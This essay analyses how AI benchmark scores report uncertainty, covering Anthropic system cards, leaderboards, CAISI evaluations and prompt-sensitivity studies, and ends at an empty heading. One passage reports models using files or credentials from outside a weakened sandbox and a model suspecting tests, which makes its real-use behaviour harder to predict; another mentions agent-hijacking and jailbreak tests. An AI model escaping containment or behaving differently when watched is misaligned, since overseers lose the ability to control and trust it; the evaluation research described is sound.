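The caption for one chart-reading test, Chartography, reads: "Scores are averaged over five runs. Shown with 95% CI." It gives the confidence level and the number of runs, but doesn't state whether the interval is for these 100 tasks or for all tasks like them. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6 percent without tools. If the interval is only for these tasks, it can be no wider than ±4.3 points. If it allows for the choice of tasks, it must be at least that wide and could reach ±9.7 points, depending on how consistently the model answers. A reader could therefore find out which it is by measuring the bar on the chart.

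For the Legal Agent Benchmark, Anthropic gives the share of tasks in which Fable 5.1 met every criterion as "19.09% (± 0.92, n=5)". The n presumably stands for five runs, but the 0.92 has at least three plausible meanings:

- It could be a standard error that allows for the choice of tasks, which for 1,235 tasks and five runs would lie between 0.50 and 1.12 points. The 95 percent interval would then be ±1.8.
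- It could be the standard deviation of the five overall scores. The average of five runs would then have a standard error of 0.41 points, which leaves out the choice of tasks.
- It could already be a 95 percent interval for these tasks alone, since that interval can be up to ±0.98.

JCGM's advice against using ± for a plain standard uncertainty is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes a third caption, from another set of Anthropic results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo, who wrote the post, objects that this could describe either a standard error or a confidence interval, and that an interval would need a confidence level. The phrase "within problems" is also worrying because, taken literally, it means Anthropic resampled the repeated answers to each problem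 and kept the problems fixed, so the bar would cover only run variance.

Arawjo found that most error bars developers had recently published were standard errors and that most had no clear label. He still welcomes them, because many developers publish averages with no error bars.

A short label can give both the confidence level and the source of the variation. For example, in a chart for ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, Anthropic describes the shaded bands as "the 95% CI, computed from the score variance across tasks".

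### Two standard errors that differ in kind

Two results can both be correctly labeled as standard errors and still be calculated by different methods. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both test agents that work through a command line, and they have almost the same number of tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, yet the standard errors for Terminal-Bench-Science are about twice as large. Anthropic explains that a given model's success rate is either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent on two-thirds of the science tasks, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks and little from the runs.

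This accounts for the larger figure but probably not for the smaller one. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 15 times on each of 66 tasks, or 990 trials in all. Treating every trial as if it came from a new task gives

√(0.558 × 0.442/990) = 0.016

or 1.6 points. The same calculation gives 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which had 660 trials, so the results match the published range of 1.6 to 2. For the science test, this method would again give 1.6 to 1.9 points, far below the 3.5 to 4.5 that Anthropic reports.

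Anthropic does not give a formula for either test, so the match could be a coincidence. But a standard error that allows for the choice of tasks could be as low as 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 only if the tasks were almost equally hard for Fable 5.1, with a standard deviation in its success rates of no more than about 10 points. That seems unlikely for tasks that range from computational biology to formal proofs.

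If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 vary as much as the science tasks, the standard error for Fable 5.1 would be between 3.5 and 4.6 points, and the 95 percent interval would be ±7 to ±9 points instead of ±3. The published figure would then be less than half the size needed for any claim about tasks beyond these 66.

### Working out an interval that is missing

Readers can sometimes calculate a missing interval from other figures in the report. Toolathlon Verified has 108 tasks in which an agent uses office, shopping and data software. Anthropic ran each task three times and published no interval, but it gave three success rates for Fable 5.1: 77.8 percent on average, 81.5 percent for at least one success in three trials and 73.1 percent for success in all three.

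The model therefore solved 79 of the 108 tasks every time, failed 20 every time and had mixed results on the other nine. This gives a standard error of 3.8 points if the score is an estimate for tasks of this kind in general, and 0.9 points if it covers only these 108 tasks.

Opus 5 scored higher, at 80.6 percent. On these tasks alone, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two models is about ±3.0 points, so the lead of 2.8 points is not quite significant. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safety classifiers on and Opus 5 with them off. The classifiers ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, which Anthropic counted as failures, so they could account for up to 1.2 points of the lead.

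Few tests in the card come with enough figures for such a calculation. If the developer published the result of every trial, readers could do it for all of them.

### Effects outside the error bar

The capabilities chapter mentions several other effects on the scores, usually in a note under the relevant test. It gives a number for only some of these effects and does not describe any of the printed intervals as including them.

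The largest number comes from DRACO, a test of research reports, which found that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. DRACO's main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and warned readers not to compare its scores directly with the original ones. Anthropic had each answer graded five times and reported the average, but averaging doesn't remove any general strictness or leniency in the judge.

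Whether the choice of judge belongs in the uncertainty depends on the measurand. A score defined as "quality according to Opus 4.6" needs no allowance for it, but a score meant to express the quality of the reports in general would need a large one. Even if the choice of judge could shift the score by no more than 10 points either way, with every shift in that range equally likely, the standard uncertainty would be 10/√3, or about 5.8 points.

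Other notes describe an effect without quantifying it. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, Anthropic found that the hidden tests rejected some solutions that were at least as good as the expected one, but it does not say how many. On FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable 5.1 lost points for editing files unnecessarily. An instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic reported only the score from the official prompt. For a set of 49 mathematics problems drawn from papers posted in June 2026, Anthropic warns that the model may have seen some of the papers in training. It also warns that scores on OfficeQA, a document test, depend heavily on the harness.

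To save effort, Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files in BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. It expects the score to be within 0.01 of the score on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this estimate is based on earlier experience, it would count as a Type B evaluation of uncertainty in metrology.

These notes resemble the disclaimers that ILAC suggests to laboratories. They are useful to anyone who reads the whole chapter, but the summary table, which most people are more likely to see, includes hardly any of them.

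### What a developer may have measured but not published

A company may have calculated error bars that it left out of its report. Anthropic averaged most scores over several trials, so it must have had the separate results and could have used them to calculate the variance between runs and an item-sampling interval in minutes.

The wording of the chapter also suggests that Anthropic had uncertainty estimates it did not publish. The chapter describes new scores on a biology benchmark as within the noise of earlier ones, and some of its Toolathlon results as matching published results within run-to-run noise, but gives no figure for the noise in either case. It also says that scores at two effort settings on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, agree within the confidence interval, but does not give the interval. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ran that test and presumably calculated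 the interval.

There are fewer such hints for prompts and judges. Anthropic may have tried many wordings without publishing the results, or used one wording throughout.

The card often gives reasons for individual decisions, such as replacing a discontinued judge or keeping a benchmark's official prompt. The capabilities chapter gives no reason for leaving intervals out of the summary table. The reason may be lack of space or a wish to keep the table easy to read, but both are guesses.

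### Safety tests and the STREAM standard

Uncertainty matters more when a company uses a score to decide whether a model is dangerous. STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

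The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria. One covers measures of uncertainty and the number of runs, and others cover the number of items, the grading and its agreement with other graders, the exact model version, the results under alternative conditions, and the methods used to elicit the model's full ability. Under STREAM, companies should also state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. JCGM's guide has no direct counterpart to this criterion.

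In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports are from spring 2025 and were written before the standard came out. For most tests, two researchers scored the report independently, and all three researchers then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment.

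All three reports included a version of the VCT, which asks models to solve problems in virology laboratory work. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report gave less information about the test as a whole. It left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included, and it met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any one test, even counting those it met only in part. The Opus 4 report reached 11 of 23.

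Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full description of how the company had elicited the model's abilities, or concrete conditions under which the company would have to abandon its conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also describe a case in which the format of a test changed how two models compared. OpenAI used a version of the VCT with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A narrower interval around the two equal scores would only have made readers more confident that the models were equally capable.

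The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or had said too little about such tests to allow a useful comparison, so typical practice in 2025 was probably worse.

### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic has filled one of the gaps on the VCT. Its September 2026 card gives a 95 percent bootstrap interval next to the average score of human experts. Anthropic does not say in the caption whether it resampled the questions, the trials or both.

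Anthropic also reports scores from before and after it updated its version of the VCT to support newer models. Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Some of this may be ordinary run variance, since the company had to run the test again. Anthropic does not consider the changes meaningful, which is reasonable for its purpose because both models score far above the expert average of 0.221 on either version. The changes would matter to a reader who wanted to know which model is better at virology.

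Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. Neither the text nor the caption gives an interval for these scores. Under the rule for accredited laboratories, a score of 0.81 against a limit of 0.80 is a clear case for reporting the uncertainty. The omission had no practical effect, because Anthropic was already treating its models as having the capability in question and had applied the safeguards.

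Elsewhere in the safety chapters, Anthropic shows individual results instead of an interval. In a test of designing RNA sequences, each model made eight attempts, and the chart plots each attempt except those below the human median. Readers can see the spread directly, without interpreting a label, but eight attempts at a single task show only the run variance.

Ratings by human experts also appear individually. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaging the three ratings would have hidden a disagreement that probably matters more than any sampling error.

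Anthropic uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks in its decision about AI research capabilities. Mythos 5.1 has an index of 161.98, with a 95 percent interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The report labels the interval properly, but the two decimal places mean little when the value is uncertain by several points.

In this card, safety results come with intervals or individual data points more often than headline scores do, but the practice is uneven. It is also sometimes hard to tell how much a given result influenced the decision. For biology and cybersecurity, the table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) usefully lists the tests that OpenAI used to assess a risk threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". The threshold tests most need a full statement of uncertainty.

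Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which biologists and other specialists worked with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The card gives the counts, so a reader can calculate a Wilson interval of 57 to 93 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the participants worked in teams and their opinions were not independent. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered its next biological risk threshold. Reed and colleagues had found a similar gap in all three reports the year before.

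Anthropic also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that they were not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 percent. If each scenario was run once and the results were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the first two would be about ±1.1 points, too wide to distinguish them. The improvement over Mythos 5 is far larger than the sampling error.

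A more serious doubt is whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the rate of 3.1 percent is too low, and running more scenarios would not correct it.

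## What leaderboards and independent evaluators publish

Leaderboards rank models from many companies on a common test, and independent evaluators test models they did not build. Both have less reason than a developer to overstate a model's performance, and some have published error bars for years. Miller noted in 2024 that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had popularised confidence intervals, while question-and-answer tests still lacked them. More evaluators now publish intervals, but most of these reflect only the uncertainty from sampling questions or votes.

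### A survey of thirteen evaluations

In April 2026 Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks and leaderboards, plus three studies that used language models to label text. For each, Messing recorded whether the published uncertainty accounts for variation due to the items, the prompt, the temperature, repeated runs and the judge, and for interactions between these, such as a judge being lenient only on certain items.

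| Evaluation | Published uncertainty | Source of variation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Interval | Votes |
| AlpacaEval | Standard error | Items |
| Arena-Hard | Bootstrap interval | Items |
| HELM | Interval or standard error | Items |
| AILuminate | Method described in its paper, only a grade on the leaderboard | Errors of the automatic graders |
| MMLU, Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI | None | None |
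| Three text-labelling studies | None for the labelling procedure | None |

Only four of the thirteen leaderboards and independent evaluators publish an interval or standard error with their results. None separates the effects of the prompt, the judge and their interactions.

Two entries in the survey look doubtful. Messing lists HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, as reporting an interval that covers variation across test items, but describes it as running three random seeds that change the worked examples in the prompt, which would measure variation from the choice of examples instead. A shorter table in the same paper lists the published uncertainty for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as covering test items, but the full survey does not. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons, which produces AILuminate. Correcting either entry would not change the overall pattern.

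The survey also covers only what a benchmark's publisher reports. Others who run the same benchmark may add an interval, as a US government institute has done for SWE-bench Verified. A study can also measure a source of variation without reporting it as an error bar. One of the text-labelling studies ran ChatGPT twice at each of two temperatures, and the two runs agreed on 91 percent of labels at the higher temperature and 97 percent at the lower.

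### Intervals over votes

On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. With a lead of d points, the stronger model should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to Messing, the site had collected about 8,000 votes per model on average. If a model wins half of 8,000 votes against opponents with known ratings, the standard error of its win rate is 0.56 percentage points. That is about 4 rating points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about ±8 points. A model rated 8 points above another should win about 51 percent of the votes between them.

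Messing marks the effect of the prompt as missing from this interval, which seems a little harsh. Users write their own prompts, so differences between prompts and between voters both already contribute to the scatter of the votes, although the interval doesn't separate their contributions. The interval will also be too narrow if a few people cast many votes each and the site treats those votes as independent. It applies only to the kind of people who use the site and the kind of questions they ask.

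A 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which Messing cites, found that removing fewer than 10 of roughly 60,000 votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were probably almost tied, so their intervals would have overlapped heavily, but a ranked list still shows one of them as the winner.

Arena-Hard replaces the voters with a language model. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with the answers of an older GPT-4. Each comparison runs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position. The interval comes from 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts.

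The Arena-Hard paper reports that the confidence intervals of 87.4 percent of model pairs did not overlap, compared with 22.6 percent on MT-Bench, an older test with 80 questions. The paper presents this as a strength, and having more questions does help. But the intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of judge, so the figure shows only how often the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, would rank a pair the same way on a new sample of prompts. Another judge might separate just as many pairs but rank some of them in the opposite order. AlpacaEval's standard error also leaves out this uncertainty, because it relies on one judge with one prompt.

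AILuminate is the only benchmark in the survey whose designers worked out how to include grader errors in a score's uncertainty. It tests whether models respond safely to prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a fixed group of AI evaluators flags violations. The technical paper derives upper and lower limits for a score from how often these evaluators wrongly pass or flag a response. In metrology, the evaluators' error would be one line of an uncertainty budget. The public leaderboard omits the limits and shows only a grade from Poor to Excellent, so a reader can't tell whether a model graded Good was close to the next grade.

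### Intervals from independent testers

Arawjo found unclear labels here too, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Scale AI, a company that runs several leaderboards, prints a figure after ± without defining it, and its full leaderboard calls the figure only a "range". The research group Epoch AI uses standard errors, but its interactive chart labels them as such in only two of its views. Arawjo came across only one report with 95 percent intervals as error bars, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and those bars are so faint that readers could miss them.

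METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it calculated confidence intervals by resampling families of related tasks, tasks within each family, and runs of each task, so the intervals account for similarities among related tasks. These intervals can be very wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit was so high partly because METR had few tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail.

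Even this interval leaves out effects that resampling the tasks cannot detect. All the tasks share METR's harness, a general bias in the human times would shift every estimate in the same direction, and the tasks may not resemble ordinary work.

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In 2025 the firm estimated the index's 95 percent interval at less than ±1 percent, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models. This interval measures variation between runs, which helps in judging whether the same tests would give the same ranking if repeated. It leaves out variation from the choice of questions, so it is narrower than an interval for similar questions in general. Much of the difference between this interval and METR's, which spans many hours, comes from what each organisation resampled, so the two widths are a poor guide to which organisation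 measures more precisely.

Messing's survey found that ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, gave no interval. Its private test sets have 100 to 120 tasks per version. For a model that solves 77 percent of 120 tasks, the standard error would be 3.8 percentage points and the 95 percent interval about ±7.5 points. ARC Prize does report the cost per task next to the score on ARC-AGI-2.

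### A government institute changes its format

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models from American and Chinese companies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its tables improved quickly between two of its reports from 2026.

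In May, CAISI (2026) published its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The results table gave whole percentages without error bars for nine benchmarks, and a 95 percent interval only for the overall rating in the last row. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a figure after ± for almost every benchmark score. The charts labeled their error bars as standard errors, but the caption of the results table did not define the ±.

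Readers can work out the number of answers, n, behind each ± with the formula √(p(1 − p)/n). For five of the tests, the results for GLM-5.2 are as follows.

| Test | Problems | Published score | Answers that reproduce the ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 198 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 489 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 489 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 210, or 7 per problem |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 220, or 4 per problem |
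| SMT 2025 | 58 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 232, or 4 per problem |

On the first two tests, the ± is an ordinary item-sampling standard error. On the three mathematics tests, it matches that formula only if each repeated answer counts as a separate problem, and the same is true of nearly all the other models' mathematics results. CAISI therefore seems to have pooled the answers from repeated runs, which makes the error bar too small for any claim about how a model would perform on similar problems.

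A score of 95.5 percent on PUMaC means that ten of the 220 answers were wrong. If the errors fell on ten different problems, the standard error for problems of this kind would be 1.3 points, close to the published figure. If they fell on the same two or three problems, it would be 2.7 points, about twice the published figure. Readers would need the results for each problem to know how the errors were spread.

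OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME. The Wilson interval for 30 problems solved out of 30 is 89 to 100 percent.

The printed standard errors for GLM-5.2 are between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but the choice of prompt had a much larger effect. CAISI reports in an appendix that it used a prompt recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI deserves credit for disclosing this, and the score is a good measurement of accuracy with that prompt. But a reader who consults only the results table will assume that the uncertainty is about one point.

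The table gives no ± for one score, DeepSeek's 32 percent on a test of hacking challenges. The institute ran only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate results for the rest. Such an estimate needs a stated uncertainty at least as much as the measured scores around it do.

The overall rating also comes from the statistical model, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that an AI model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ depends only on θ − δ. The institute converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May report, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. If the errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, so the two models are not clearly distinguishable. This is consistent with CAISI's description of the two ratings as similar.

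The interval of ±28 depends on the set of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the institute's set, which includes private tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The institute committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't choose them to get this result. But many other sets would have been reasonable, and another might have given a lag of five months or ten. The report gives the lag as "about 8 months", without an interval.

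### Publishing the best of many results

An interval calculated only from the published result cannot account for unpublished results. Suppose a developer submits K equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation σ, the published score is too high by E(K) × σ on average, because the developer selected it for being high. E(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

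| Versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 50% |

The interval in every row has the correct width but the wrong centre, and resampling the winner's votes or items would only reproduce that centre.

The last row corresponds to a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which Messing summarises, found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the launch and published only the best variant's score. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 4 rating points, the published score would have been about 8 points too high.

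Some of the winning variant's lead was presumably real, because the variants were not equally good. New votes collected after the choice would remove the part of the lead that was luck, but not any part that came from suiting Arena's voters in particular. Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from Arena could raise performance on that kind of data by up to 112 percent, with no corresponding gain on other benchmarks. Providers could withdraw unfavourable scores, and proprietary models received 61.4 percent of the data from all comparisons.

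Messing simulated the same mechanism for tests with an AI judge. The K attempts differ in the prompt, the judge and other settings, so σ includes more than sampling noise. The best score of ten attempts was on average 0.26 points too high when the simulation used variances from an experiment in which models rated texts from 1 to 5. In a version based on safety tests, the excess was 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale.

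The judge accounted for 73 percent of the variance that a developer could exploit. Averaging over eight prompts instead of one reduced the developer's advantage by only 12 percent, while averaging over three judges reduced it by 30 percent. Averaging over five prompts and three judges together reduced it by 46 percent. These figures apply best to companies that run their own tests and can choose the judge. On a leaderboard with a fixed judge, a developer can still tune a model to produce the kind of answers that judge scores highly.

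Messing adds that 27 attempts would inflate a score roughly 40 percent more than ten attempts would. The formula gives about 30 percent, and Messing's rounded value of 1.95 for E(27) gives only 27 percent.

In JCGM's terms this is a recognised systematic effect, so an evaluator should correct it instead of widening the interval. The cleanest way is to make the selection on one set of data and measure on another. CAISI did this in its test of agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in emails or documents that the model reads. It tried 31 public attacks, selected the best for each model on a development set, and measured that attack's success on a separate test set.

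Its test of harmful cyber requests also uses the most effective of 30 public methods for getting around a model's safeguards, but the description doesn't mention a separate set of requests for choosing that method. The test has only 30 requests. If every method truly worked on 20 percent of such requests and the results were independent, the best of the 30 methods would appear to work on about 35 percent.

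### Missing documentation

A reader could estimate some of the missing components if evaluators at least published their settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers public results into one database with a common format. It checked 50,461 records, each for one model on one metric of a benchmark, for the minimum information needed to repeat the test. It defined this minimum as the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it added the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

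Of these records, 96.5 percent lacked at least one field. The maximum length was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. None of the records for agent tests gave the plan or the limits. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside party. On average, the outside parties had filled in 16.6 percent of the basic fields and the developers 0.0 percent.

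The last figure looks too low. The database collects results automatically, mainly from leaderboards and evaluation software, so it may miss a setting that a developer describes in a paragraph of a long report. Anthropic's system cards, for instance, name the harness for many tests. The audit is therefore better evidence of what someone comparing scores in bulk can find than of what developers have disclosed. In one respect it probably understates how much information is missing, since the minimum list does not include the random seed or the hardware.

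The benchmarks were also thinly documented, although scores were always present. Across 635 benchmarks, the median record had 10.7 percent of its 28 documentation fields filled in. These fields cover details such as a test's purpose and known limitations.

In an earlier audit, *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports by hand. The reports dated from 2023 to 2025 and came from developers and outside groups. The researchers rated them from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.15 for describing how the evaluation worked and 1.30 for limitations, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for conflicts of interest and similar matters.

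Outside evaluators did not consistently get higher ratings than developers. The reports by government AI safety institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 averaged about 1.2 over all nine categories, while an earlier report from the UK institute averaged 0.67. METR's three reports averaged between 0.78 and 0.89. A Google paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average, 1.44. Staufer and colleagues rated only how thoroughly each report described its work, so a poor evaluation could get a high rating if the report described it thoroughly.

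An evaluator's access to a model limits which components of uncertainty it can measure. A team with a week and a small budget may be able to run each item only once. If the report leaves this out, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found no variance between runs or never measured it.

Academic papers have similar gaps. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16 percent used any statistical test. Some of the others may have published error bars without running a test, but many benchmarks evidently come without an example of how to decide whether two scores differ.

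### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests. The draft is meant for developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. The public could comment until the end of March.

AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* (July 2026), written for outside evaluators, builds on that draft. The network, also called NAAIMES, connects institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The document's only request for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals is one sentence in a list of common problems to look for when debugging a test. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

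A separate AAIMES Network post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, goes further and proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It defines the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it gives an interval of 74 to 89 percent, which matches the Wilson interval. This definition makes the measurand clear but limits the error bar to uncertainty from the choice of questions.

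The two documents together can be compared with the six questions drawn from metrology's norms.

| Metrological question | What the network's guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Is the measurand defined? | Yes, in detail: purpose, construct, protocol, settings and scoring |
| Is there a statement of uncertainty? | Yes, for almost all evaluations |
| Is the type of interval clear? | Several types allowed, no explicit rule on labels or coverage factors |
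| Are the components listed? | No budget, but full logs and records of settings |
| Are missing sources disclosed? | Yes in general terms, without a figure for each |
| Are shared effects included? | Varied items and checks on judges, but no allowance in the interval |

The guidance is strongest on describing the test. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact code and every setting they tried, and keep the logs of both the model and the judge. It also warns that output varies even at temperature zero, for example because a provider processes requests in batches. An outsider with all these records could reconstruct much of an uncertainty budget.

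The network recommends comparing automated judges' grades with human grades on a representative sample. Evaluators may also use several judges, measure how often they agree, or apply prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to correct a much larger set of automatic ones. Under JCGM's rule on corrections, the final interval should also include the uncertainty in the estimate of the judge's bias, since that estimate comes from a small sample of perhaps 50 human grades.

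The network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, though it notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Separating the items protects against publishing the best of many attempts, but it makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark with 198 items, about 40 to 59 would remain for the final score, and at 90 percent accuracy the standard error would rise from 2.1 points to between 3.9 and 4.7.

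An evaluator who followed this advice would publish a wider error bar than a careless one who tuned and tested on all 198 items. Readers who take a narrower bar as a sign of quality would prefer the careless evaluator's result, even though it is worse.

None of this guidance covers every kind of test. The network's document leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. In November 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft about these studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is short for Super Intelligence). NIST, the national metrology institute of the United States, is also still developing methods for a full uncertainty statement. Its report on ARIA, a pilot programme for testing AI in realistic settings, lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the areas still under development.

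## Experiments that vary the prompt or repeat the run

An evaluator can find out how much a score depends on the prompt by keeping the model and the items fixed and changing only the wording, the layout or the order of the answers. Repeating the test with nothing changed shows how much the score varies by chance. On multiple-choice tests, the best reasoning models are far less sensitive to changes in the prompt than the models of 2023 were, but there are large exceptions.

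### Early results on formatting and answer order

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering of prompts. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks, with 1,000 items per task. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is a gap of 76 points for Meta's Llama 2 13B. In one case, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent.

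Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. If either Llama 2 13B or the larger Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with a different format. In 76 percent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. In those cases, an evaluator who looked only at the item-sampling interval would have been confident in whichever model led with the chosen format.

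*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) ranked 11 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Small changes moved some models by as many as eight places in the ranking. The changes included replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, but also using a different scoring method, so the prompt alone does not account for all the effects.

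In a cleaner experiment on three subjects, only the order of the answers changed. One model, Yi-6B, lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while the top two models kept their places. Ranks can exaggerate such changes. After the shuffle, only 1.6 points separated seventh place from ninth, which is well within the sampling error for a few hundred questions.

### Scoring errors that look like prompt effects

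Many of these early experiments used log-likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers instead of having the model write one. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this method and overly strict answer matching caused much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma 2 wrote out its answers and a judge compared them with the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open models, switching from log-likelihood scoring to the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates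 from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models always come in the same order.

A judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Results remained somewhat sensitive to the prompt template even with a judge. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation for the four open models was only 0.50. When people graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions, only 52 percent received the same grade under all 12 templates. An average can still be fairly stable when many individual answers change, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

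### Whether the effect has shrunk

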